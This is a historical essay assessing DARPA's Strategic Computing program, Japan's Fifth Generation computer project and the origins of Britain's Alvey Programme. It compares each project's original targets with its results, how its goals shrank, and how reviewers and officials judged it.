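| Written language | Understand questions and reports in ordinary English | About 5,000 words in a Navy system by 1986 | Met, within narrow subjects |
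| Naval battle management | Five cooperating expert systems for the Pacific Fleet | Two in full operation by the late 1980s | Partly met |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment | Dropped from the plan in 1987 | Missed |
| Generic expert systems | One tool for many applications, with 30,000 rules | Separate custom-built systems | Missed |
| Parallel machines | A trillion operations a second by about 1990 | 8.6 billion in 1991, a trillion in 1996 | Late, but a real advance |

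Roland and Shiman contradict themselves about the speech result. In their chapter on AI, they write that speech recognition exceeded its targets and that systems meeting the 10,000-word goal were running by the end of the program. Later in the book, they report that the best system that worked for any speaker handled 1,000 words in the fall of 1989. At that time, DARPA's speech program could not cope with noise, stress or natural grammar, and its manager was aiming for only 5,000 words by 1993. A commercial product, Dragon Dictate, could recognize 30,000 words, but only at 30 words a minute and after adapting to one person's voice.

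The later passage is more believable because it gives a system, a date and an accuracy figure. A manager who expected to reach 10,000 words by 1993 is unlikely to have set a target of 5,000. The research may have sped up after 1989, but Roland and Shiman name no system that met all the original conditions at once. Even so, speech recognition was one of the program's best results. DARPA had abandoned the field in the 1970s for lack of progress, and by the 1990s companies were selling products based on it.

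Written language was easier for computers to handle when the subject was narrow, and two systems showed that they could deal with ordinary English within those limits. One let Navy staff type questions about ships in their usual terms. The other processed reports of equipment failures, beginning with air compressors.

By the late 1980s, the Navy was using two expert systems for battle management. One tracked the readiness of its ships, and the newer one compared the strength of American and hostile forces. The Navy also adopted DARPA's method of developing such systems by giving users a rough version early and continuing to improve it. A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* had more trouble. It could not keep up with events in real time, and its developers at Carnegie Mellon had to improve it without seeing the information it contained because they had no security clearances.

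Vision and generic expert systems were the worst disappointments, for similar reasons. Computers became fast enough to take in the data from a camera, but nobody found a general method for interpreting it. DARPA relied on two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to each build a general expert-system tool that could explain its reasoning, handle uncertainty and plan ahead. They got many of the parts to work but could not combine them, and both went back to building custom systems for clients.

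The parallel machines can be compared only approximately with the 1983 target, because the original target of a trillion operations was for a signal processor and the later figures are for general scientific computers. The program showed that computers with hundreds or thousands of processors could work. Finding uses for them was harder, because many problems, including most of those in AI, were difficult to divide among so many processors. John Alic, who reviewed Roland and Shiman's book for Issues in Science and Technology, notes that 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

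### DART and the Gulf War

The strongest financial claim for the program rests on DART, a system for planning military transport. Before DART, skilled planners worked out mostly by hand which ships and aircraft were available, how to load them and where delays would occur. A big move could take weeks to plan. DART used expert systems to cut this to hours and could produce alternative plans. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

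Roland and Shiman report, without naming a source or giving figures, that DART "is said to have" helped enough in the Gulf War to justify everything the program spent on AI. The AI part of Strategic Computing had a budget of about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987. If those years were typical, it cost about $200 million over the decade, excluding the military applications. To support the claim, someone would have to show that DART saved at least that much compared with the old way of planning. The savings in planners' time could not come close to that sum, so nearly all the savings would have to come from better use of ships and aircraft, or from getting the troops there sooner.

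DARPA takes large risks, and by some estimates 85 percent of its projects fail, so a few big successes have to pay for the rest. An agency can reasonably ask to be judged by its total return, but it should ask in advance and count every project. In 1983 DARPA promised intelligent machines, and DART joined the program only around 1990. Repayment through DART is therefore a criterion adopted after the fact, and nobody has shown that the program met it.

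### The verdicts

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never came together as a system. They also think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most. Alic complains that they give no plain verdict, but they give two compatible ones. The program failed to produce the machine intelligence DARPA had used to sell it, but it was a good way to fund computing research.

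Alic thinks it would be misleading to call the program a failure, because there are few ways to measure such a mixed collection of projects and new military systems take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. That delay is a good reason not to judge the program by the weapons in service in 1993. But he overstates the lack of measures, since DARPA's planners had set numerical targets for vocabulary, rules and computing speed, and dates by which vision software should have specific abilities.

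Several former DARPA managers have made a longer-term case for Strategic Computing. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) concede that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed", but see them as early attempts to combine vision, reasoning, planning and action in one machine, a goal DARPA pursued for half a century. After Strategic Computing, researchers mostly worked on these abilities separately. DARPA tried again to combine them in the 2000s, with its desert races for driverless cars and a software assistant that led to Apple's Siri.

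This history supports the case for DARPA as a patient funder of AI, but it is weaker evidence for Strategic Computing itself. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the 2005 race, credits his team's emphasis on machine learning, whereas Strategic Computing had expected most of its progress to come from hand-written rules. The program trained researchers and supported Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, so it deserves some credit for what came later, but the cars do not show that its plan was sound. Salisbury judges the smaller advances more harshly, given the money spent and how far they fell short of the original goals.

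### The commissioned history

DARPA commissioned the fullest evaluation of the program, but the historians who wrote it went on to continue without the agency. In 1992 Roland, a historian at Duke University, proposed a three-year study with Shiman as his research associate. Squires wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story from the interviewees' point of view. The historians insisted on using other evidence as well.

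The contract took eight months to settle. Duke wanted to promise only the historians' best effort to explain the program, while DARPA, through its contracting agents, demanded a manuscript it found acceptable. A new agent accepted Duke's terms, but the dispute returned when the contract was due for renewal. The second contract, signed in February 1995, required the historians to get the buyer's approval before publishing anything.

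DARPA never rejected a text. Howard Frank, the new head of its computing office, decided to cancel the history because he thought a favorable one would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. He relented after meeting the historians, then changed his mind again. Roland heard that enough money to finish the work was already on its way, but when nobody would confirm this in writing, he ended the project early. He and Duke University covered the shortfall.

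Roland and Shiman therefore had reason to resent DARPA, which could have biased their book, but it does not read as vindictive. They found no sign of a cover-up, although DARPA never gave them full access to its records and they got better documents from former employees' garages, attics and basements. They also never found an account of the program's cost, so Roland requested one in 1998 under the Freedom of Information Act. The reply listed payments totaling $1,000,417,775.68.

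## The Fifth Generation project: from intelligent computers to a parallel inference machine

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) took about three years to settle what its Fifth Generation project should promise. From 1979 a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo studied what computers the country would need in the 1990s. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a nonprofit body with government and industry support, organized the work. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) came out in September 1981, a month before the conference that announced the project. JIPDEC (1982) published a summary the following March. These documents are the natural baseline, and they set goals both for what the computers would do for people and for what sort of machine would do it.

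### The promises of 1981

Users would talk to the new computers in everyday language and show them pictures and documents. The machines would learn, associate ideas, draw inferences and write programs from descriptions in ordinary words. JIPDEC expected their intelligence to "approach that of a human being". It named five basic applications: machine translation, question answering, speech understanding, image understanding and problem solving. The conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1981), include a research plan for an "intelligent man-machine interface" separate from those for inference and knowledge bases, so speech and images were a substantial part of the proposal.

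JIPDEC attached no figures to these abilities in its summary. For translation, press reports at the time mentioned a 100,000-word Japanese-English dictionary and 90 percent accuracy. The social goals were even vaguer. They included higher productivity in farming and fishing, energy savings and help with the costs of an aging population. C. Read, who directed a research organization for the main British banks, urged the conference to set clear and specific social objectives instead of "general 'motherhood' statements that no-one can disagree with".

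The committee was much more exact about the machine. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the committee's proposals by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers. They called for a prototype, after ten years of work, with a thousand processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). Furukawa was writing at the end of the project, when he knew the results, but Compute! (1983), a magazine for owners of home computers, had already reported the figure of a billion. It estimated that big computers could then manage no more than 100,000 LIPS and an Apple II about 100.

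The machine had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as a large computer of 1983. That target was ambitious but broad, since a machine could meet it with only a tenth of the speed at the top of the range.

### What foreign admirers expected

The project's best-known foreign admirer was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems who lectured at the 1981 conference. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book presenting the project as a challenge to American leadership. A magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), began with Sun Tzu's ancient treatise on war and its lesson that knowledge is power.

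Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project's research, was more cautious. Ahl (1984) interviewed him in Tokyo that April for *Progress on the project* and asked about applications from Feigenbaum's book, such as bigger catches for fishing fleets and better energy management. Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect such results from the first ten years. He also said he had long held "a very skeptical opinion of AI".

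Fishing and energy were both in JIPDEC's own summary, so the inflated expectations cannot simply be blamed on foreigners such as Feigenbaum, who believed the official forecast. JIPDEC had presented fishing and energy as uses for the computers of the 1990s, not as things the project would deliver. But it expected fifth-generation computers to be widely used in that decade, and the project would not finish until the decade had begun.

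Newspapers exaggerated the project's cost. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described a "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the moon landing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

### Logic programming as the link

The planners had one set of goals for software and another for hardware, and they chose logic programming to connect them. A short program for finding a connecting flight shows how the computer searches for an answer:

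```
flight(tokyo, paris).  flight(tokyo, london).  flight(london, oslo).
via(A, B, C) :- flight(A, B), flight(B, C).
?- via(tokyo, X, oslo).
```

The first line states three facts. The second is a rule saying that a traveler can go from A via B to C if there is a flight from A to B and another from B to C. The sign `:-` means "if". The third line asks where to change planes between Tokyo and Oslo. Prolog, the leading logic programming language, tries the facts in order. It sets X to Paris, finds no flight from Paris to Oslo, goes back, and tries London, which works. Prolog does this search automatically, so the programmer writes no instructions for it.

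AI researchers liked the form because much of what they wanted to express already looked like a set of rules. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) gives the example of the grammar rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. This rule translates directly into one line of Prolog, and Prolog's built-in search then analyzes the sentence.

Hardware engineers were interested for a different reason. The program above lets the computer check Paris and London in either order, so two processors could in principle check both at once. If that worked on a large scale, engineers could build a parallel machine whose basic operation was inference, and AI researchers could write programs for it without planning what each processor should do. Looking back after four years, the project's leaders described this link as a conjecture.

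### From Prolog to KL1

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to run the project, and its researchers started with Prolog. They soon found that Prolog had no good way to express concurrency (many activities running at the same time and exchanging data), which Furukawa called a serious problem. They studied newer languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and by Ehud Shapiro, and then one of the ICOT researchers, Kazunori Ueda, designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). ICOT made it the core of Kernel Language 1 (KL1), the language of its parallel machines.

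GHC looks like Prolog but handles alternatives differently. Each rule begins with a guard, a test that must succeed before the computer can use the rule. When several rules could apply, the computer takes the first one whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. Computer scientists call this committed choice. Suppose one rule sends the traveler through Paris and another through London, and each guard checks only whether the flight from Tokyo has a free seat. If the Paris guard succeeds first, the program commits to Paris, finds no flight to Oslo and fails. A Prolog program would have gone back and found the route through London.

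Under this restriction, the program never takes back a choice, so it can safely act on one by sending a message, printing a page or starting another process. An operating system does such things constantly, and it cannot undo the printing if a later step fails. The computer also does not have to keep a separate version of the data for every alternative it might return to. A rule can wait until another process has supplied the data its guard needs, which gives the programmer a simple way to coordinate hundreds of processors.

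Fuchi's 1987 paper includes measurements of what this style of programming could do. On the same computer, a sentence analyzer written in Prolog took 112.5 seconds to analyze one long English sentence, while one written in GHC took 1.75 seconds. The difference can't be attributed to the language alone, because the two programs also used different methods and compilers. The sentence had five possible analyses, so the GHC program could explore alternatives, but its designers had to find a method for doing so, whereas Prolog would have provided the search automatically.

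According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the word "kernel" in KL1's name reflected a wish to recover Prolog's search abilities later, on top of the new language. That never happened, and KL1 kept its basic character to the end. Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success, because it let one group at ICOT build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it.

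ICOT's researchers were the right people to make this change of method, but it also affected the project's measure of success. The speed target was still set in logical inferences per second (LIPS). However, a given number of LIPS in KL1 is not equivalent to the same number in Prolog, because a Prolog machine has to be able to undo its steps, while a KL1 machine never revisits them.

### The stages and the shrinking list of goals

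The committee had divided the project into three stages, which ended up as follows.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Develop the basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Build small and medium-sized subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–1992 | Build the complete prototype | ¥25 billion |

MITI paid for all of this but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance, so every year the funders could question the goals and refuse to continue paying. The eight participating computer companies contributed people instead of money. By April 1984 they had supplied 35 of ICOT's 42 researchers.

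The first stage finished on schedule and produced a database machine and a machine that ran logic programs on a single processor. Just before the second stage, the project made the deepest cut to its goals. In August 1984 Fuchi told the New York Times that the project had drastically reduced its spending on vision, speech understanding and translation, according to a summary of the article posted to an online discussion group (Laws 1984, *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*). ICOT had kept what it regarded as the core: reasoning, written language and programs that help write other programs. Funding for the second stage was to be half of what the planners had wanted.

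Ahl's magazine interview with Fuchi, which described ICOT as working on translation between Japanese and English, appeared in the same month that newspaper readers learned ICOT had cut that work back.

Government finances determined the size of the cut. Japan had a large deficit and was trying to stop all spending increases except those for defense and foreign aid. The project's managers probably chose which goals to scale back, and they defended the choice in public. They argued that vague early goals naturally become narrower, that the first budget proposals had been too generous, and that private companies were already working on the problems ICOT had dropped.

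Their argument about vagueness is weak, because speech, images and translation were among the most concrete items in JIPDEC's summary. Their argument about money is better. Qualified researchers were scarcer than funds, and Fuchi said he "felt it was rather difficult to spend 100 billion yen". The project eventually spent a little over half that sum. Even after the cut, its average annual spending doubled from about ¥2.7 billion in the first stage to ¥5.5 billion in the second. ICOT was therefore giving up goals while its budget was growing. The companies may well have been better placed to work on speech, but any success would then belong to them rather than to the project.

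Fuchi was much more open than DARPA, which never released its second plan for Strategic Computing. He named the goals that had lost funding when the project had spent only about ¥8 billion of its eventual ¥54 billion. But he described only a change in spending and did not set out a new test of success.

Translation stopped being part of the project during the second stage. Fuchi told translation specialists at Hakone in September 1987 that the project "does not directly include machine translation", although it still worked on natural language and its results might be useful to translators. A separate national project at the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute had taken over the large electronic dictionaries that translation needs, work that Fuchi said had begun as an idea within the Fifth Generation project. Moving the work was a sensible way to continue it, but it meant that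 the final evaluation did not cover translation, the first application on JIPDEC's list.

In October 1989, early in the final stage, ICOT showed one of its parallel machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The machine was the size of two refrigerators and had 16 processors. ICOT had a 64-processor version in Japan but considered it too heavy to bring. Fuchi told reporters that the project's main goal was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, not language comprehension. By that measure, he said, "we have made very satisfactory progress".

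Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter on Japanese technology, called the machine "quite a step down from 1,000 to 64". The comparison was unfair because the planners had promised a thousand processors for the finished prototype, due three years later. Ewing Lusk, a computer scientist at Argonne, thought the project was more or less on track. He was right about the hardware, but Fuchi had made parallel processing the main goal after he knew it was going well.

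The last change, made midway through the final stage, gave the project an extra year to evaluate and improve the complete system, for a total of eleven years. The delay was minor and well explained.

The official description of the project had also changed. Kurozumi's 1991 paper *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* gave its objectives as new computer technologies, "especially parallel processing and inference technologies". In its closing account, ICOT wrote that the project had "achieved its initial goal", which it defined as a computer that draws inferences from knowledge bases and uses large-scale parallel processing. This definition does not mention speech, images or translation. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, described the technical goal in retrospect as "Parallel Inference technologies".

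None of these descriptions is false. Parallel inference had been part of the plan since 1981, and it was the part with a numerical target. But JIPDEC had introduced the inference machine as a means of building computers that people could talk to, and by the end the machine itself had become the goal. This narrowing was unusually public. Fuchi disclosed each step, but he did so over five years and to three different audiences, so anyone who wanted the full account had to piece it together.

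### What ICOT built

ICOT and the companies produced five models of the parallel inference machine, or PIM. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors, and PIM/m had 256. They ran PIMOS, a parallel operating system that managed the processors for programs written in KL1. ICOT called the result the world's fastest and largest computer system for knowledge processing, but few other systems competed in that category.

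In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Sten-Åke Tärnlund, one of the foreign experts who assessed the project in 1992, put the PIM's performance at 100 million LIPS and said it had the potential for more. Other published figures go up to about 150 million. Furukawa's forecasts for later machines support the lower number. He expected a future circuit board to reach 20 million LIPS, which he called 100 times as fast as a PIM board, which held one processor. That implies about 200,000 LIPS per processor, or about 102 million for all 512.

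ICOT therefore reached the bottom of its target range with half the planned number of processors. The whole machine was about a thousand times as fast as a large computer of 1983, even though each processor was only about twice as fast. Furukawa thought that a machine filling a large cabinet might reach the top of the range, 1 billion LIPS, by about 2000.

The applications included programs for theorem proving, legal reasoning, genetic analysis, circuit design and natural language. ICOT reported that its theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, about 86 percent of the ideal 256-fold speed-up. This was an excellent result, but it measures only how well the program divides among processors, not whether the machine is faster than another computer at the same price.

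### Why ordinary microprocessors caught up

The original target did not include that comparison. The committee had set an absolute speed, so the project could reach it and still produce a machine that nobody had reason to buy.

The case for special hardware was reasonable in 1981 because conventional computers ran logic programs slowly. ICOT's engineers built processors in which every item of data carried a tag that identified its type. The hardware could check the tag directly, while an ordinary processor needed extra instructions, so ICOT's processors had an advantage over ordinary ones of the same age.

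But such an advantage lasts only if the special processor improves as quickly as its rivals. During the 1980s manufacturers developed RISC microprocessors, which carry out a small set of simple instructions very fast. Because manufacturers could sell these chips for every purpose, from office work to engineering, they could afford to keep improving them. A research project that built a few large machines could not keep up. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that RISC performance was still growing every year, and that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog it.

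ICOT's figures show that its single-processor machines quadrupled in speed every three years. If ordinary microprocessors improved at the same rate, a specialized machine that started out five times as fast would lose its lead in about three and a half years unless its makers replaced it. ICOT's parallel machines improved more slowly. Furukawa estimated that each processor in the PIM was only about two and a half times as fast as one in the experimental parallel machine that preceded it.

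In 1992, Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, did not think this settled the matter. He argued that most manufacturers were starting with fast conventional hardware and working toward better ways to program it, while ICOT had started with the programming language and worked down to the hardware. If the speed gap closed, he thought, the Japanese researchers might be better placed because they had more experience writing parallel programs. But he also recognized that manufacturers could add faster hardware to their existing products much more easily than they could persuade customers to adopt a new language.

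The special hardware also isolated ICOT's software, because its large KL1 programs ran only on the project's own machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious use. When the main project closed in March 1993, researchers began two more years of work to move KL1 and PIMOS to Unix.

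## How the Fifth Generation project was judged in 1992

ICOT held a workshop on 3 June 1992, during the Tokyo conference where it presented its results, to collect evaluations of the project and thank its guests for ten years of cooperation. Fuchi chaired the meeting, which was closed so that people could speak freely. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 foreign participants. Ten of them had ten minutes each to present their views and five more for questions.

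### The reviewers and their audience

ICOT's *Preface* (1992) to the proceedings states that the organizers chose the speakers from foreign researchers who had collaborated with the project. Several reviewers were frank about their ties. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) wrote that he had shared Fuchi's vision of logic-based computing since they talked in Tokyo in 1979. He had lectured at the 1981 conference and, during a two-week visit in 1990, had encouraged ICOT to make theorem proving one of its main applications, so he was partly judging the results of his own advice. He admitted that readers might consider him biased, but asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science.

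Keith Clark, whose work had helped inspire KL1, began his report by declaring a "vested interest". Tick had worked full time at ICOT in 1988. Michard (1992) was an exception, since he had never dealt directly with ICOT's researchers. But he worked in a different field, so in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* he concentrated on how Japan should use the results and left the assessment of the science to others.

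The audience included three officials from MITI's electronics policy division, managers from the computer companies and members of the group preparing the official evaluation. ICOT's future was at stake, because the project was due to end in March 1993 and MITI was already planning its successor. *The Merits and Faults of Fifth Generation Computer Research* (Hwang 1992), an assessment from South Korea's science policy institute, reported that the founding committee for MITI's next program, Real World Computing, had met two weeks earlier.

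Shapiro (1992) wrote that the workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials he counted. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the ministry to keep ICOT open. Shapiro, a leading logic programmer, was one of the speakers. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the talks, and the speakers' agreement made him think their opinions were perhaps "sensible after all".

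That is weak evidence, since people with the same training and interests can agree without coordination. The reviewers also had something to gain. Shapiro proposed that ICOT give about fifty outside research groups grants of ¥10 million a year each. The total, ¥500 million, would have been about a seventh of the project's 1992 budget, and groups like his could have applied.

The speakers' criticisms are more convincing because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. The speakers also seemed to agree that ICOT had limited its influence by producing software that ran only on its own machines.

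### The reviewers' criteria

Bibel described four ways to judge the project. An accountant would count how many of the targets in the 1981 plan ICOT had reached. A journalist would compare the results with what the public had expected, and an economist would measure the economic effect. Bibel preferred the scientist's method, which compares the world after the project with what it would have been like without it.

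He considered the accountant's method "rather meaningless" for basic research but still gave its result. He thought ICOT had met all its core targets and had good reasons for dropping "some less central topics". This verdict depends on what counts as core, since speech, images and translation had been three of JIPDEC's five basic applications.

Bibel blamed the project's bad press on exaggerated expectations. He wrote that the original report had included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets. This is a damaging admission from an ally, because if the planners used the vision to win political support, the project's funders had good reason to treat it as a promise.

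Bibel said the project would be "a total failure" by the economist's measure, because its economic effect was probably close to zero. He thought that effect might become enormous later.

By the scientist's measure, Bibel called the project an outstanding success. ICOT had shown that a single logic-based language could be used both to design a machine and to write its operating system, PIMOS, which had about 133,000 lines of code. Japanese computer scientists had won the respect of their foreign colleagues. Bibel also counted Alvey, ESPRIT and the American industry consortium MCC as direct consequences of the project. He rightly asked what would have happened without it, but mostly answered by listing what happened afterward. He did not estimate what the same engineers might have achieved with ¥54 billion and a different plan.

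Tick emphasized that the project had trained a generation of computer scientists. At ICOT, engineers from rival companies worked with one another, universities and foreign researchers. They used electronic mail, which Japanese companies did not normally provide in the early 1980s. An unusually large share of the engineers earned doctorates, and several changed employers, although Japanese engineers traditionally stayed with one company for life. Tick called his opinions unsubstantiated and admitted that it was difficult to compare ICOT with other Japanese laboratories.

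Hwang reported that 184 young scientists and engineers came to ICOT from the companies. If the project's only purpose had been to train them, it would have cost almost ¥300 million a person. The true cost per person is lower because others learned from the project without joining ICOT, but training alone could hardly justify the expense. Tick himself wondered whether Japan needed a national project of this size to create such networks.

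Shapiro judged the project by the goals he had recorded in a 1982 report about it. He had forgotten the report until an ICOT manager showed it to him, and he changed his talk after reading it. The goals were to develop integrated hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's prestige through original research that ICOT would share with the world. Shapiro now considered both goals "fully achieved".

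His method was fair in one important respect, because he had recorded the goals before anyone knew the results. But neither goal included a number. His verdict on the first was also generous, because a system that ran only on a few special machines was not ready for the main applications of the 1990s.

Shapiro was stricter in judging the project against a hope he had shared with other supporters, that ten years of work would prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior and that commercial applications would be well on their way. He concluded that ICOT had shown the approach to be practical, but had not shown its "conclusive superiority". He partly blamed a lack of time, but mainly the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed its applications. He thought the people who needed the programs should have written them. The US Navy's ship-readiness system, which its users had helped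 to specify, supports his view.

The table compares these measures with the project's founding documents.

| Measure | In the founding documents? | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of targets | Yes | Bottom of the speed range reached; speech, images and translation dropped |
| Public expectations | Partly, since JIPDEC forecast nearly human intelligence | Missed |
| Economic effect | Yes, as a forecast for the 1990s | Close to zero |
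| Net scientific effect | Original research was an aim, with no measure attached | Success, according to Bibel |
| Training | At most a hoped-for side benefit | Success, according to Tick |
| Integrated system and international contribution | Yes, in general terms | Met, according to Shapiro |
| Superiority to other approaches | No | Not shown, according to Shapiro |

Apart from machine speed, the project did best on measures for which nobody had said in advance what would count as failure.

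### The press and Fuchi's reply

Two days after the workshop, the New York Times published an article headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The article reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", had missed many of its goals, and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper agreed with Tick about one benefit, the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

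According to one assessment, the project's technical path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since gone in another direction, so Japan's ability to stick to its plans had become a liability. Bibel praised the project's unchanged long-range goals as a major virtue. Both assessments exaggerated how constant the project had been. ICOT had given up important goals years earlier, though it had kept logic programming and special hardware.

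Fuchi told his critics, "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless." Now, he said, people inside and outside Japan were criticizing the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The two criticisms are consistent, since a project will probably miss a reckless goal, though he had a point if the same people had first called the goals impossible and then complained that he missed them. Fuchi could have defended himself better by pointing out that he had publicly announced the biggest cuts in 1984.

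Hwang reached a mixed verdict at the end of June. The project's goals had shrunk, and Hwang cited another recent report that listed four failures: the thinking machine, programming in natural language, pattern recognition and a standard operating system. But according to Hwang, evaluators considered trained people the project's most valuable achievement.

### The official Japanese evaluation

A MITI committee on basic computer technology began its own evaluation in November 1991. The committee concluded in its June 1992 interim report that the project had succeeded in making an international contribution. Its *Final Evaluation Report on the Fifth Generation Computer Project* followed on 30 March 1993.

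The committee was not much more independent than the foreign reviewers. Its chairman at the time of the workshop, Hidehiko Tanaka of the University of Tokyo, had worked closely with ICOT throughout the decade, according to Tick. The committee also used the workshop as evidence of foreign opinion, quoting one of the ten speakers, Gilles Kahn of the French computing institute INRIA, who said that before the project Europeans could see Japan's technology but not the faces of its researchers.

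The committee compared the results with the original targets, which DARPA never did for Strategic Computing, but it made the comparison more favorable to the project. It gave the speed target as 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the planners' range, and reported that ICOT had greatly exceeded it, with a peak of more than 150 million. It also described the hardware as five models with more than 1,000 processors in total, whereas the plan had called for a thousand in one prototype.

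The committee was more candid about speech and images. It acknowledged that the project had not got as far as building systems for communicating with users. It said researchers had discovered how much background knowledge a computer would need to interpret speech and pictures, and had therefore concentrated on written language and ways to represent knowledge. This is a good scientific reason for changing a goal, but in 1984 the project's managers had defended the cuts by citing the budget and the work of private companies. Both explanations may be true, but anyone who read only the final report would think that the research alone had caused the change.

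The committee's figures also bear on Shapiro's question about superiority, and show that parallel inference was a large advantage for some problems and a small one for others. With 256 processors, ICOT's theorem prover ran 400 to 1,000 times as fast as a leading American one on a workstation. It also solved some open problems about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure. ICOT's program for solving systems of equations was less impressive. On the slowest benchmark it took 443 minutes with one processor and 66 minutes with sixteen, while a rival program took 90 minutes with one.

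The committee concluded that the project had opened a new generation of computing. It predicted that people would recognize the true breakthrough once parallel machines and knowledge processing were freely available. It set no date for this, so the prediction could not be proved wrong, though it may be a reasonable hope for basic research. Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, was more restrained, writing in a summary that Kahaner reproduced that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

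### Free software and the follow-on project

In the week of the workshop, the Japanese government announced that it would give ICOT's software to anyone who wanted it. The New York Times contrasted this generosity with the fear of Japanese domination that the project had once caused. Bibel and Shapiro saw the release as a contribution to the world. Shapiro's 1982 report had already mentioned a plan to share the results internationally, which supports their view and shows that MITI did not invent this purpose to make unwanted software look like a gift.

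Shapiro warned that ICOT's software would "simply die" without continued support. The reviewers wanted ICOT to move it to ordinary computers, and the MITI committee recommended the same in its interim report. Bibel had suggested keeping ICOT open for about five more years, but it got a two-year follow-on project, from April 1993 to March 1995.

According to Kahaner, ICOT planned to release a version of KL1 for ordinary single-processor Unix computers in September 1993. It was supposed to run ten times as fast as the earlier Unix version and include tools for finding errors and measuring performance. A version for parallel Unix computers was due in the second quarter of 1994. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* calls the resulting system KLIC. The follow-on was a sensible answer to the reviewers' main complaint. It also meant ICOT spent its last two years separating its software from the special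 machines it had developed over the previous decade.

MITI described its next program, Real World Computing, more cautiously. The program had some striking technical targets, including a parallel system with about a million processors. But Hwang reported that the ministry emphasized basic techniques for "flexible information processing" and said the purpose was not to develop a computer as such. This may have been a more honest description of research, but it also gave future evaluators less to check.

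### Later reassessments

Many people at the workshop also helped write the project's early history. The magazine Communications of the ACM published *The Fifth Generation Project*, a long collection of personal perspectives (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993). Eight of the collection's nine authors, including Fuchi, were on the workshop's list of participants.

MITI's own research institute then published Nakamura and Shibuya's study *Japan's technology policy* (1995). In a 1996 journal article with the same title, they rejected the criticism that the project had produced no commercial results. They argued that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the main aim was basic research to benefit the international community.

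Furukawa's account of the planning gives this some support. He recalled discussions about shifting national projects from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to science. But "never" is too strong. According to the MITI committee, the project began under a policy of contributing internationally while developing Japan as a technologically advanced nation. Nakamura and Shibuya's version of the goal omits the aim of developing Japan. JIPDEC had also forecast economic benefits, including higher productivity.

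Journalists still judge the project by whether anyone used its results. In 2024 The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* described it as "Ultimately Ignored Domestically and Abroad". The newspaper also wrote that thousands of researchers had joined, which makes the failure look larger. Hwang puts the number of company researchers at ICOT at 184, though others worked on the project in the companies' own laboratories.

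In May 1996, the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan published an article titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* in a feature on the project's results and unfinished business. The project's connection to AI had not been in doubt in 1981, when JIPDEC was promising computers with nearly human intelligence.

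## The Alvey Programme in Britain

The Alvey Programme, Britain's answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, grew partly out of a dispute over research grants. In 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of GEC, a large electronics and defense company, and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided that the best way to fight the cut was to propose a national program that would need far more money. Japan announced its project that October, which strengthened their case. This account comes from *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), which is based partly on 61 interviews.

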